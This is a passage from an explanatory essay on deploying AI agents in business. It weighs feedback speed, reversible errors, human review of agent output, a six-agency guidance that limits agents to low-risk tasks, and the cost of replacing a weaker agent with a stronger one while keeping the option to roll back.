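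Slow feedback reverses the result. If every error takes ten days to discover, the first agent makes 52 errors before it learns the rules and the second makes 30. The two conditions, fast feedback and reversible errors, don't always occur together. A company may notice within minutes that it paid the wrong account and still never recover the money. A wrong price is easy to correct but could go unnoticed until the quarterly accounts.

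GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a strong agent can learn unfamiliar rules quickly when both conditions hold. They don't show that a stronger agent would learn a company's software faster, because much of what happens in that software is hidden from the agent.

Human review can also compensate for an agent's unreliability. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants came into wide use despite imperfect reliability because programmers review their suggestions before they take effect. With that review, an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest can be a useful assistant, though they would not accept it as an autonomous system. The guidance from the six agencies restricts agents to low-risk tasks and makes no exception for work that a person reviews. A company that applied the restriction to drafts and suggestions would lose much of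 the benefit for little extra safety.

Keeping an older agent also costs money. In the example at the start, the company loses €100 a day more if it leaves the weaker agent in the old job than if it replaces it with the better one. It can replace the agent without giving the new one more authority. If losses then rise while the tasks and limits stay the same, the company has reason to suspect the new agent's world model or its planning, and it can return to the old agent while it investigates.
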